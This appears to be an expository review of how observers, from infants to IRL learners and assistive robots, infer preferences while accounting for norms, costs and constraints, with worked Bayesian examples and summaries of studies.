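Sanctions are easier to see because they happen in public. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left them out of their experiments but note that a sanction both shows that a norm exists and gives people a reason to follow it. When someone pushes into a line, a complaint from a person who has already been served is better evidence of a rule than a complaint from the next person in line, who loses time and may be objecting out of self-interest.

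A change of rule can help the learner tell whether people wanted to do what the old rule required. If a deli starts handing out numbered tickets, customers who disliked standing in line will sit down until their number comes up, while those who enjoyed it may keep standing. The learner still has to assume that nothing else changed at the same time, such as the number of chairs.

### When people also say what the norm requires

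Asking people what they want, instead of inferring it from their behavior, can also mislead. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran argues that people often misstate what they want because of social pressure, which he calls preference falsification. His best-known case is Eastern Europe before 1989, where many people who disliked communist rule supported it in public. Each of them could see the others' support but not their doubts, so the speed of the regimes' collapse surprised even their opponents.

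Social pressure also affects what people say when asked about a norm. Suppose a customer thinks the queueing rule is silly and would get 2 units of satisfaction from saying so, but would suffer 5 units of embarrassment. They will say they approve of the rule 95.3% of the time. Someone who does approve, and would lose 2 units by denying it on top of the same embarrassment, will say so 99.9% of the time. Hearing "I approve" therefore gives the learner almost no information about whether the customer approves, and a learner that treats the answer as independent confirmation of the behaviour will count the same social pressure twice. Anonymous questions help if people believe their answers are anonymous.

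A norm can even survive when nobody favours it. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three newcomers together with no established norms, each tried out rules it thought might be in force, and the others took this as evidence that those rules were in force. The group settled on a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose. A learner that treated those norms as preferences would attribute desires to the group that none of its members had.

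### Aren't internalised norms preferences?

Some people would wait their turn even if nobody could see them, because pushing in would feel wrong. Arguably, these people want to obey, so a learner that attributes their waiting to a preference has made no mistake. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's formula seems to support this view, since it subtracts a penalty for breaking a norm from the agent's reward, whether the penalty comes from guilt or from anything else.

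The objection is right that the customer has a preference, but that preference is for treating the others fairly, and the learner has instead recorded a preference for standing in line for ten minutes. If the deli offered everyone a way to order ahead, a customer who cared about fairness would happily use it, but an assistant acting on the recorded preference would turn it down on their behalf.

Some people would keep queueing even if everyone agreed to drop the rule. Their habit no longer depends on the norm, so the learner can fairly treat it as their own preference. Whether the learner should act on that preference is a separate question, as it is with adaptive preferences.

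## How do people separate cost and ability from desire when they judge others?

A colleague who sees the commuter get off the bus every morning can't tell from that alone whether the commuter likes buses or has no car, and an IRL learner faces the same problem. Experiments suggest that people start allowing for effort and constraints very early in life. But in one of the best-known findings in social psychology, adults infer attitudes from behaviour even when they know that somebody ordered it.

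### Reward minus cost

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people understand each other through a simple theory of choice. They assume that others pick the plan with the highest utility, where

utility = reward of the outcome − cost of the actions

and that nobody acts on a plan that costs more than it brings. An observer who sees an action works backwards using Bayes' rule:

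P(rewards, costs | action) ∝ P(action | rewards, costs) × P(rewards, costs)

Most IRL methods give each step a single reward, which mixes how much a person wants to reach a place with how tiring the walk there is. The naive utility calculus separates the reward of arriving from the cost of walking. That cost depends partly on the walk, since longer walks take more effort for everyone, and partly on the person, since some people find walking harder than others.

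The theory describes how people think others choose, which may differ from how people really choose. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compare it to intuitive physics, which is too simple but good enough for everyday life.

Suppose a neighbour can either fetch a cake from a bakery or stay at home, which has a reward of 0. An observer thinks the neighbour is equally likely to be keen on the cake (a reward of 5) or mildly interested (a reward of 1), and assumes the neighbour's choices are noisily rational.

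| Cost of the trip | Chance that the neighbour is keen, if they go | Chance that the neighbour is keen, if they stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (bakery next door) | 61% | 3% |
| 4 (bakery across town) | 94% | 22% |
| The neighbour can't go out | Never happens | 50% |

If someone crosses town to fetch a cake, that is strong evidence that they want it, but fetching one from next door is only weak evidence. Staying at home suggests more strongly that they don't want the cake the closer it is, but it reveals nothing if the person can't go out. Inability is therefore the extreme case of a cost, one that no reward can outweigh.

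The neighbour might also enjoy the walk and not care about the cake. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that any behaviour can be split into costs and rewards in several ways. This resembles the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found between planners and rewards. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people first assume that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and try other explanations only if this one fails.

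### What babies infer from effort

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested 80 babies with animations of an agent and two other characters, a square and a triangle. The agent jumped a low barrier to reach the square but turned back from a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach the triangle but turned back from a high one. If jumping the barriers costs 1, 2 and 3 units, a rational agent that behaves this way must value the square at between 1 and 2 units and the triangle at between 2 and 3.

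The agent then stood on level ground between the two characters and approached one of them. Babies tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so those who had worked out the agent's preference should look longer when it chose the square. Two more experiments used ramps and gaps instead of barriers.

| Obstacle | Babies | Average looking time, less valued character chosen | Average looking time, more valued character chosen |
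|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

The agent accepted and refused each character equally often, so the babies couldn't have relied on counting its choices. The ramps ruled out distance and speed as cues, and the gaps ruled out height. Liu and colleagues compared several computer models of the babies' expectations, and only the one with abstract costs and rewards accounted for all these results and those of earlier studies.

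Looking times varied a lot, with standard deviations of 11 to 18 seconds, so the results show a group tendency rather than something every baby does. They also don't show whether babies think of cost as effort or as physical force, or whether they would count risk or mental effort as a cost.

### Who can't climb?

By the age of five, children can infer rewards if they know the costs, and costs if they know the rewards. In *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2015) showed five-year-olds a puppet that chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but chose cookies when the cookies were closer. The children recognised that the puppet preferred crackers, which it had chosen when the costs were the same. If they had only counted its choices, they would have thought it liked both equally.

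Another of their experiments resembles inverse constrained reinforcement learning, because the children knew the rewards and had to infer an inability. One puppet liked crackers more than cookies, and another liked both equally. The experimenters put the cookies on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither puppet had tried to climb. The other puppet had no reason to climb, so its choice gave no evidence about its ability.

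How hard an action is for someone also affects moral judgements. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which two-year-olds saw one puppet make a toy play music on the first attempt and another succeed only after several. At first, the toddlers judged the more competent puppet to be nicer. But when both puppets refused to help a parent with the toy, the toddlers judged the less competent one to be nicer. Refusing an easy favour suggests ill will more strongly than refusing a hard one.

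Children also understand that people act on the rewards they expect, which may not be the ones they get. Four-year-olds watched two puppets choose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and then one puppet said "yuck". The children correctly judged that this puppet was the one that had never seen the fruits before.

### What else was in the box?

Even when the effort is the same, how much a choice reveals depends on the alternatives. *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010) tested whether children take this into account. A squirrel puppet looked into a box of toys and picked out five red discs. Children aged three and four then saw a disc, a flower and a cylinder, and had to choose the toy that Squirrel liked. They did this twice, with different toys the second time. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues,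 2014) reports the scores in the last column. The middle column shows the probability that five random picks would all be discs, if each pick had the same chance of being a disc.

| Share of discs in the box | Chance of five discs by luck | Times the children chose the disc, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 3% | 1.29 |
| 18% | 0.02% | 1.67 |

The puppet did the same thing each time, so the difference must have come from the toys it left behind. Random guessing would give a score of 0.67. The children may therefore have inferred some preference even when the box contained only discs, or they may just have picked the toy they had seen the puppet take.

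The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes a similar experiment with children aged 18 to 24 months. An adult took five toys of one kind from a box and played with them happily. That kind made up either 18% or 82% of the toys in the box, and the toddlers inferred a preference for it only when it was scarce. In Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues' *When Choices Are Not Personal*, preschoolers took one person's selections as evidence of that person's taste, but not of other people's.

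It is less clear whether young children use proportions. In *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?* (2020), three- and four-year-olds had to judge from the mix of objects in two boxes which was more likely to give them the object they wanted. They did no better than chance, and neither did 12-month-olds. But *Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information* (2019) measured toddlers' pupils as a puppet drew balls from a box, and found that 24-month-olds took into account both the mix in the box and the puppet's bias. In the experiment by Kushnir and colleagues, a child may only have needed to notice that the puppet kept passing over the flowers.

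### When something blocks the better option

A single choice can suggest a preference, but less so if something prevented the person from choosing differently. In *Young children infer preferences from a single action*, Pesowski, Denison and Friedman (2016) told children stories about someone who took a worse toy instead of a better one. Children aged three and four were more likely to infer that the person preferred the worse toy when the person took it than when the person took neither. Children aged five and older were less likely to infer this preference if a physical constraint had limited the person's action.

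The same paper suggests that people learn about different kinds of constraint separately. Children aged five and six allowed for physical constraints and for social or moral ones, but had difficulty with constraints on what the person knew. Adults allowed for physical constraints and lack of knowledge, but not for the fact that a toy belonged to someone else. They may have judged the ownership norm too weak to explain the choice.

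Constraints that never change are harder to notice. A child who has only ever seen people take the bus may not wonder whether they could have driven. *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices* tested 133 children aged 5 to 12, some of whom first saw people who could choose freely. The children who did were better at allowing for a constraint later, especially if they were older and the other option was hard to reach rather than absent. Amemiya and colleagues also report that first seeing people with more choice makes children more sensitive to constraints, including those that only make an option less likely.

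Stereotypes can lead children to overlook constraints. *Stereotypes Decrease Children's Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice* tested 246 children aged 5 to 10 with choices such as a girl playing with a doll. Most inferred that she liked dolls even if she had nothing else to play with. Children who were already sure that girls like dolls could reach this conclusion without treating the forced choice as evidence, but they would still be relying on a stereotype where they should rely on evidence.

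### The options people turn down

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested how closely adults follow the noisily rational model when they infer preferences. In their version of the model, an option's utility is the sum of the utilities of everything in it.

In their small example, every item has a utility of 1 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4. Before seeing any choice, an observer therefore expects item X to have a utility of 1.40. The table shows what the observer should expect after different choices.

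| Option chosen | Options rejected | Expected utility of X |
|---|---|---|
| X | None available | 1.40 |
| X and A | X and B | 1.40 |
| X and A | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A; B | 1.56 |

If X is the only option, or comes with every option, choosing it doesn't show whether the person wants it. The choice is stronger evidence that they want X if they rejected more alternatives, and weaker evidence if the chosen option includes an extra item, since they may have wanted that item instead.

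To test this, Jern and colleagues gave 85 students cards showing 47 such choices. Half saw bags of sweets and half saw sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X, or could tolerate it. The rank correlation between the model and the students' average rankings was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. The model had no parameters fitted to the students' answers.

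The students gave the lowest ranks to choices with only one option. The model treated these the same as choices where every option included X, but the students apparently found it more obvious that the person had no choice when there was only one option.

A version of the model that considered only how likely a choice would be if the person liked X best performed poorly, with a correlation of −0.51 with the rankings for sweets. It treated forced choices as strong evidence of liking X best, because someone with that preference is certain to take X when there is nothing else. But someone who hates X is also certain to take it in that situation. The full model corrects for this by dividing by the overall probability of the choice.

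A second experiment, with 160 people online, extended a study that the psychologist Darren Newtson published in 1974. In one comparison, Lee chose a bag with sweets X and A over two other bags of two sweets each, while Rachel chose X alone over two single sweets. Lee turned down more sweets, which suggests a stronger preference for X, but he also got an extra sweet, which suggests a weaker preference. Newtson's principles don't determine who has the stronger preference for X. The model assigns Rachel a slightly stronger one, which matches the participants' judgments.

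In a third experiment, 30 people judged that making the same choice several times was better evidence than making it once. If they thought others always pick the best option, a repeated choice would add no evidence. People therefore seem to expect some noise in others' choices, as most IRL methods do.

The model was less successful with shocks, where simple rules, such as counting the shocks a person accepted, matched many individual students' rankings better. The shock choices involved picking the least bad of several poor options. Freedman and colleagues' robot made its worst mistakes in that situation, so people may not be a reliable guide there either.

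Jern and colleagues assumed that all the options had equal costs. *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions* asked people to infer costs and rewards jointly from how agents moved through complex scenes. A model that also inferred both fitted people's judgements better than one that inferred only goals.

### Essays written to order

In 1967, the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked students to read an essay for or against Fidel Castro, supposedly by a classmate. They told some readers that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that an instructor had assigned it. According to *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2015), readers then answered ten questions about the writer's true attitude, for a total score between 10 (strongly against Castro) and 70 (strongly in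 favour).

Readers thought the essay reflected the writer's views when the writer had chosen the side freely and also, though less strongly, when the instructor had assigned it. Jones and Harris considered the inference about assigned essays a mistake, because the assignment already explained why the writer took that side.

Many later experiments found the same pattern, which psychologists call the correspondence bias. A common explanation, the "fundamental attribution error", is that people overestimate the effect of character on behaviour and underestimate the effect of circumstances.

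In a 1995 review of the causes of the correspondence bias, Daniel Gilbert and Patrick Malone proposed that observers may be unaware of the situation, have unrealistic expectations about how people behave in it, or misinterpret the behaviour itself (summarised in Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022, *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*). For example, a colleague may not know that the commuter has no car, may know this but assume that anyone who really wanted to drive would have bought one, or may mistake the commuter's tired expression at the bus stop for a dislike of work.

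Other psychologists argue that people infer character automatically and often fail to correct for the situation, because correcting takes effort. The colleague would then know everything relevant and still get the wrong answer. Better information would help with the first two of Gilbert and Malone's causes but might do little about this failure to correct.

### Is the inference a mistake?

Walker and colleagues argue that readers are right to infer something about a writer's views from an assigned essay, because writers don't always do what the instructor asks. In a 1980 experiment they cite, fewer than 70% of students complied when asked to write in favour of a controversial school policy. Someone who writes a pro-Castro essay on request is therefore a little less likely to be a fierce opponent of Castro than someone picked at random.

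Their model adds the person's disposition, d, to the strength of the situation, s:

P(action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + d)))

They apply it to a museum visitor who puts money in a donation box. Before the donation, the observer's estimate of d averages 0. The same donation then leads to very different conclusions:

| Situation | s | Inferred disposition to donate |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor must choose between donating and lunch | −3 | 0.75 |
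| Nobody is watching | 0 | 0.39 |
| A guide stands over the visitor and pleads for money | 3 | 0.08 |

The inferred generosity never quite reaches zero, because a true miser would have walked past the guide.

The same reasoning applies to the Castro essays. Suppose 30% of students support Castro (d = 1) and the rest oppose him (d = −1). If students can choose which side to argue, 73% of supporters and 27% of opponents write in his favour. If an instructor orders them to write in his favour, and the order has a strength of 2, the value Walker and colleagues use, these figures rise to 95% and 73%.

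| Why the writer argued for Castro | Chance that the writer supports him |
|---|---|
| Free choice | 54% |
| An order, which the reader takes to have a strength of 1 | 43% |
| An order, which the reader takes to have a strength of 2 | 36% |
| An order that nobody could disobey | 30% |

Jones and Harris assumed the last row was the right answer, so they counted any higher estimate as a mistake. If the order's true strength is 2, an estimate of 36% is correct, and a reader who says 43% has underestimated the pressure.

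The model reproduces the pattern that Jones and Harris found, but this is limited support for the model because their study didn't measure how strong readers thought the order was. Walker and colleagues had to choose plausible values, and they report that all reasonable values give the same general pattern.

Michael Morris and Richard Larrick collected more direct evidence in 1995. According to Walker and colleagues, Morris and Larrick repeated the Castro experiment and also asked readers how likely different people would be to write the essay if they were ordered to and if they weren't. The readers' conclusions about the writer were consistent with these estimates. So the readers seem to have reasoned correctly from what they believed, but they may still have misjudged the pressure.

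A 1982 study by George Quattrone also makes it hard to blame these errors on a general tendency to ignore circumstances. He told readers an essay writer's opinion about marijuana and asked whether features of the experiment might have influenced the essay. Readers inferred outside pressure even when the writer's opinion was enough to explain the essay. In the model by Walker and colleagues, this is the same inference in reverse. Neither cause fully determines the action, so seeing the action raises the estimate of whichever cause is unknown.

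Some psychologists reject the distinction between character and situation. The writer may have obeyed to please the instructor, and that desire is also part of the writer's character. On this view, the readers were wrong about which desire the essay revealed. A learner makes a similar mistake when it treats obedience to a norm as enjoyment of the required act.

### Seeing the constraint and judging its force

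People did well in experiments that showed them all the information they needed. The babies saw the barriers, the preschoolers saw what was in the box, and the students saw every rejected bag of sweets. Readers of the Castro essays knew there was an order but had to guess how many people would disobey it. In everyday life, an observer often doesn't know that a constraint exists.

This difference explains much, but not all, of the apparent conflict between the two groups of findings. Seeing a constraint doesn't help observers who already have a convincing explanation for the behavior. In the stereotype study, most children concluded that the girl liked dolls even though they could see she had nothing else to play with.

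An observer who can't see a constraint can still consider that there might be one. Suppose the bakery is next door, but the neighbour has broken an ankle and can't go out. The observer sees the neighbour stay at home but doesn't know about the ankle.

| Probability the observer gives to "can't go out" beforehand | Inferred chance that the neighbour is keen, after one day | After five days |
|---|---|---|
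| 0% | 3% | About 1 in 48 million |
| 10% | 20% | 48% |
| 50% | 42% | Almost 50% |

The right answer is 50%, because staying at home isn't evidence of what someone who can't leave wants. The observer in the top row becomes more wrong every day because they can explain the absence only by a lack of interest. The observer who starts with a 10% suspicion that the neighbour can't leave soon realises that even a mildly interested neighbour would have gone out by now, and stops treating the absence as a sign of indifference.

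## How do assistive robots infer what users with motor impairments want?

The designers of an assistive robot know from the start that its users have trouble moving, but they still have to work out how each person's impairment affects the commands that person gives. If they get this wrong, the robot will treat a command the user couldn't give as one the user didn't want to give.

People with severe impairments control robot arms and powered wheelchairs with whatever movement they have. Some push a joystick, some press switches around a headrest (a head array), and others sip and puff on a straw. A two-axis joystick is enough to steer a wheelchair, but a robot arm has six axes for the position and angle of its hand, and at least one more for its gripper (*An assistive robot that enables people with amyotrophia to perform sequences*). Users therefore switch between modes that each control a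 few axes. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* cites an estimate that switching takes 17.4% of task time. It also cites an expert user who sometimes needed up to 45 minutes to eat one piece of fruit with a robot arm.

Users' commands are unreliable. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes the available control channels as low-bandwidth, noisy and tiring. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020), which compared three interfaces, one participant couldn't use the joystick because they had no upper-limb control, and another couldn't use the head array because they wore a neck brace. In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020), Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall note that tiredness, stress and saliva in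 the straw can cause unintended sip-and-puff commands. The interface also limits users, as it did Li and colleagues' joystick operators. When Gopinath and colleagues restricted a joystick and a head array to the commands of a sip-and-puff device, people performed worse with both.

### Inferring a goal from commands

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control the same device together, and the robot usually has to infer the person's goal in order to help. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) treats the goal as a hidden variable, and Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, develop the method further. Their robot applies Bayes' rule to the user's commands:

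P(goal | commands) ∝ P(goal) × product of P(command | state, goal) over the commands so far

The robot calculates the likelihood of each command using Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy model, in which commands that serve the goal better are more likely. It uses only the user's commands as evidence. If its own movements counted too, the robot would become more confident in a goal simply because it had started moving towards it.

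Many earlier systems helped only after predicting a single goal with high confidence. When Javdani and colleagues tested one of these on a feeding task, it took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach that confidence and helped for only 31% of the time. Their own robot weights every possible goal by its probability and chooses the movement with the lowest expected remaining cost. It can therefore turn the fork and move it towards the plate before identifying which bite the user wants. Users finished faster and with less joystick input. They preferred this method for feeding, but had no clear preference in a simpler grasping task.

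*Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018) also infers the user's intent from commands. Its evidence includes how closely the direction of the user's command matches the one the robot would choose, according to *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

Javdani and colleagues wrote the user's cost function by hand and used the same one for everyone. Their model allows for random errors, but not for one person's difficulty pushing a joystick in a particular direction.

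### The two cups

Suppose a user wants the cup on their left, but a weak arm makes it hard to push the joystick that way. Another cup is straight ahead. Of the user's ten commands, four come out as left and six as straight ahead. The robot starts by assigning the two cups equal probability. Under a standard model, 80% of commands should point at the goal. Under a model fitted to this user, only 40% of commands should come out as left when the user wants the left cup.

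| Model | Left commands expected if the user wants the left cup | Left commands expected if the user wants the cup ahead | Probability of the left cup after the ten commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 20% | 6% |
| Fitted to the user | 40% | 20% | 74% |

In the standard model, each left command multiplies the odds of the left cup by 4, and each straight command divides them by 4. The two extra straight commands therefore make the odds 16 to 1 for the cup ahead, a probability of 94%. In the fitted model, a left command doubles the odds of the left cup, and a straight command lowers them by only a quarter (0.6/0.8 = 0.75). Four left and six straight commands therefore give odds of 2⁴ × 0.75⁶, or about 2.8 to 1, for the left cup.

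As with the commuter, more data of the same kind makes the wrong model more confident. After 30 commands in the same proportions, the standard model favours the wrong cup by 4,096 to 1, while the fitted model gives the left cup a 96% probability. The mistake is also hard for the user to correct, because once the robot starts moving towards the cup ahead, they have to push left to stop it, the command they have trouble with.

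The fitted model works only because the user's commands still depend on which cup they want. If the user could push left only 20% of the time, they would produce the same commands for either cup, and the robot would need other evidence. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) presents a system that picks the control mode in which the user's next movement should best distinguish the goals. If one cup were on a higher shelf, for example, the system could switch to vertical movement. Javdani and colleagues deliberately avoid seeking information like this because earlier work suggests that people get frustrated when a system treats them as a source of answers.

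The user could also say which cup they want. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), a man with quadriplegia named an object aloud, and the robot then helped him line up its arm. The robot didn't have to infer the goal from his movements, but it could still misidentify the object. In one trial it mistook a cup for its lid, which was partly why the task took 1.25 minutes longer than without assistance. Speech is also less useful for goals that are hard to put into words, such as exactly where to set a cup down.

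### Modelling unintended commands

Gopinath and colleagues separate what a user wants the robot to do, the physical action they intend, and the physical action the device measures:

P(wanted | measured) ∝ P(wanted) × sum over intended actions of P(measured | intended) × P(intended | wanted)

They estimate the last two probabilities for each user. In one test, the screen shows a robot movement and the user selects the matching physical action, which shows how well they remember the controls. In the other, the screen shows an instruction such as "soft puff" and the device records what the user actually does.

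Suppose a hard puff switches modes and a soft puff moves the robot forward. The user remembers the right action 90% of the time. Their hard puffs come out soft 30% of the time, and their soft puffs come out hard 5% of the time. The probability that the robot measures a soft puff is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 36.5% if the user wants to switch modes, and 88.5% if they want to move forward. If the robot has reached a corner where 90% of users would switch modes, there is a 79% chance that a user who gives a measured soft puff wanted to switch. If both goals had been equally likely beforehand, the chance would be 29%.

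When the system is confident that a command was unintended, it can either block the command or replace it with the inferred one. Gopinath and colleagues tested both with ten people, who steered a simulated robot with a sip-and-puff device. Replacing commands significantly improved success and reduced workload. Blocking them kept mode switches to the minimum of five in successful trials, while users without help needed up to three times as many. But trials took longest with blocking, because users had to work out the right command themselves.

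The participants followed fixed paths, so the system had good prior information about what they should do next. The results therefore show that it can correct slips during a known task, but not that it can infer an unknown goal from poor commands.

### When the user misunderstands the controls

Users can also give the wrong command because they expect it to do something else. Suppose a user facing a robot arm wants the cup on their left and pushes left, but the arm moves to its own left, which is the user's right. A system that assumes the user understands the controls will infer that they want a cup on their right, even if their hand is steady.

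In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer a user's beliefs about how a system responds to commands. The assistant can then work out what the user expected a command to do and make the robot do that. Gopinath and colleagues object that this approach attributes every poor command to a false belief, so it cannot represent a physical slip. They also object that the assistant always issues its own inferred command instead of sharing control with the user.

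Designers can instead change the controls to match what people expect. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (Rajapakshe, Odobez and Senft, 2025) presents a robot that learns a path from two demonstrations and follows it while the user makes corrections with a joystick. In a pilot study, people expected a sideways push to have opposite effects depending on whether the robot was working to their left or their right, so the designers made the controls work that way. In a study of 20 able-bodied people, the new controls reduced workload compared with an earlier version. Three wheelchair users then tried the system on the same tasks, which included loading laundry and painting.

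### When no known goal fits

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the robot's list, even if the user wants something else. Suppose the list contains a cup on the left and a cup straight ahead, but the user wants a bottle on the right. Eight of their ten commands go right and two go straight. If the robot's model has 80% of commands pointing at the goal and 10% in each of the other two directions, the robot will assign a 98% probability to the cup ahead. The eight commands to the right are equally unlikely for both cups, so only the two straight commands favor one cup over the other.

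The robot could avoid this by adding "none of these" to its list. If all three directions are equally likely under that option, the ten commands are about 2,600 times as likely under it as they are if the user wants the cup ahead. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) use the same general idea in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*. When none of the robot's known goals explains the user's input, the robot hands back control, watches the user do the task and adds the new goal to its list. They report that this outperformed earlier methods when the user had a new goal, and still worked well when the goal was familiar.

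A poor fit doesn't show whether the user has a new goal or is having trouble with the controls. If the trouble is physical, a robot that hands back control withdraws help when the user needs it. The robot might also learn the wrong goal from an unaided attempt, by treating movements the user couldn't avoid as part of what they wanted.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses large pretrained models to infer a wider range of goals, including subtasks such as "open the oven", which can change during the interaction. A longer list of goals could help with the bottle, but it wouldn't prevent the two-cup mistake, because the left cup was already on the list.

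### Helping without inferring a goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an assistant should increase the user's empowerment, meaning their ability to control what happens, instead of guessing their goal. In a predictable world, empowerment over a fixed number of steps is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the user can bring about. If a robot arm hovers where the user can reach either of two cups, the user has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. If the arm has moved so far toward the right cup that the user can't bring it back to the left one, the user has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The assistant should therefore keep the arm where the user can reach both cups.

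Empowerment is hard to calculate when movement is continuous, so Du and colleagues use a faster approximation. They tested it in a user study with a difficult simulated control task, and also describe situations in which their method avoids errors caused by goal inference.

This method still requires information about what the user can do. If the assistant assumed the user could easily push left, it would calculate 1 bit for both positions of the arm and have no reason to hold the arm back. This is the same error the learner made when it assumed the commuter had a car. Keeping options open can also interfere with finishing a task, since the user eventually has to give up one cup to drink from the other.

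### Who took part in the user studies?

Researchers often test assistive systems on people without impairments. *CoNav Chair* (2025) evaluated a wheelchair that shares control with its user. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) gathered feedback from potential users with severe impairments, but only people without motor impairments operated the physical robot. *Sensor-Placement-Agnostic Sonomyography* (2026) tested an interface designed for people with tetraplegia on participants with and without impairments. Styler, Deng and colleagues, however, recruited only wheelchair users for *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (2025).

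| Study | Participants with injuries or impairments | Participants without |
|---|---|---|
| *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* | 8 | 12 |
| Gopinath and colleagues | Not stated (10 in total) | Not stated |
| Rajapakshe and colleagues | 3 | 20 |
| *CoNav Chair* | 0 | 21 |
| Styler and colleagues | 12 | 0 |
| *Sensor-Placement-Agnostic Sonomyography* | 3 | 6, one of whom had a frozen shoulder |
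| Yang and colleagues | 2, one of whom used the robot at home | 0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1 | 14 in the main study |

Zhou and colleagues combine a person's commands with those of a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In tests on a real arm, the model alone succeeded on 8.3% of attempts, and able-bodied users alone on 34.5%. Together they succeeded on 64.3% to 77.4%, depending on how the system combined their commands.

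One of the three ways of combining them sets the model's share of control according to how closely the two commands agree:

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 × cosine of the angle between them))

This could go wrong for the user with the two cups. If the model is heading for the cup ahead and the user's attempt to push left comes out straight, the two commands match and the model gets more than 99% of the control. Even if the user manages to push left, at a right angle to the model's movement, they get only half of the control. The able-bodied participants seldom had to deal with such slips, so their results are weak evidence of how often this would happen to someone with an impairment.

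Users of Styler and colleagues' robot move the arm near an object and tap a touchscreen to start an automatic movement, rather than relying on the robot to infer their goal. This assistance roughly halved the median workload score in both kitchen tasks. Participants succeeded in opening a cabinet on 39% of attempts with the joystick alone, compared with over 90% with assistance. Several had avoided the joystick mode that turns the wrist, so the door bounced back. One participant explained that "the wrist ones are really hard". A learner that assumed all the modes were equally easy might instead infer that participants disliked turning the wrist or didn't much want the cabinet open.

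### Abilities that change within a day

A model fitted to a user in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. Suppose the user with the two cups gets tired, and only two of their next ten commands are left. The morning's model would now assign a 71% probability to their wanting the cup ahead. If the tired user pushes left 20% of the time whichever cup they want, the correct probability is 50%.

Yang and colleagues saw this kind of variation during 12 days in a user's home. He controlled the robot through sleeves that detect faint electrical signals in his forearm muscles. Accuracy changed from day to day, and after a night without sleep he seemed to miss several prompts. The researchers retrained the system a median of twice a day, most often because a sleeve had shifted or its electrical contact with the skin had changed. They also reduced the right hand's gestures from five to three because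 the system couldn't recognise all five reliably. With three, it was 98.0% accurate in tests.

Frequent calibration burdens the user. A system needs about 96 prompted attempts to estimate a 40% success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Gopinath and colleagues allowed up to five seconds per attempt. At that limit, calibration could take eight minutes for one command, or about half an hour for all four sip-and-puff commands. The effort may also tire the user enough to change the success rate. Styler and colleagues planned a single six-hour session, but split it into two shorter visits after their first five participants reported significant fatigue.

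A robot could avoid some of this by learning from everyday use. If the user ends up drinking from the left cup, the robot can assume that all ten commands were aimed at that cup. But if the robot had steered the user to the cup ahead, and the user had accepted that cup to save effort, the robot would record the wrong goal and become more likely to repeat the mistake.

### Users who prefer control to speed

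Users may also reject help even when the robot has correctly inferred their goal. Six of Styler and colleagues' 12 participants preferred the assisted mode, five preferred the joystick alone and one had no preference. Those who chose the joystick valued control and flexibility, and several wanted to beat the automatic system's time. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Gopinath and others with 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. Some participants in that study also preferred to keep control even when it made their performance worse.

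The participant with quadriplegia in Zhou and colleagues' study ranked unassisted control first, both in simulation and on the real arm. On the real arm, assistance reduced his task times by 15.5% without changing his success rate, but he rated the work as harder, between 36.7 and 44.2 out of 100 with assistance and 27.5 without. He was a very experienced robot operator and had no training with the assistance, so other users may well feel differently.

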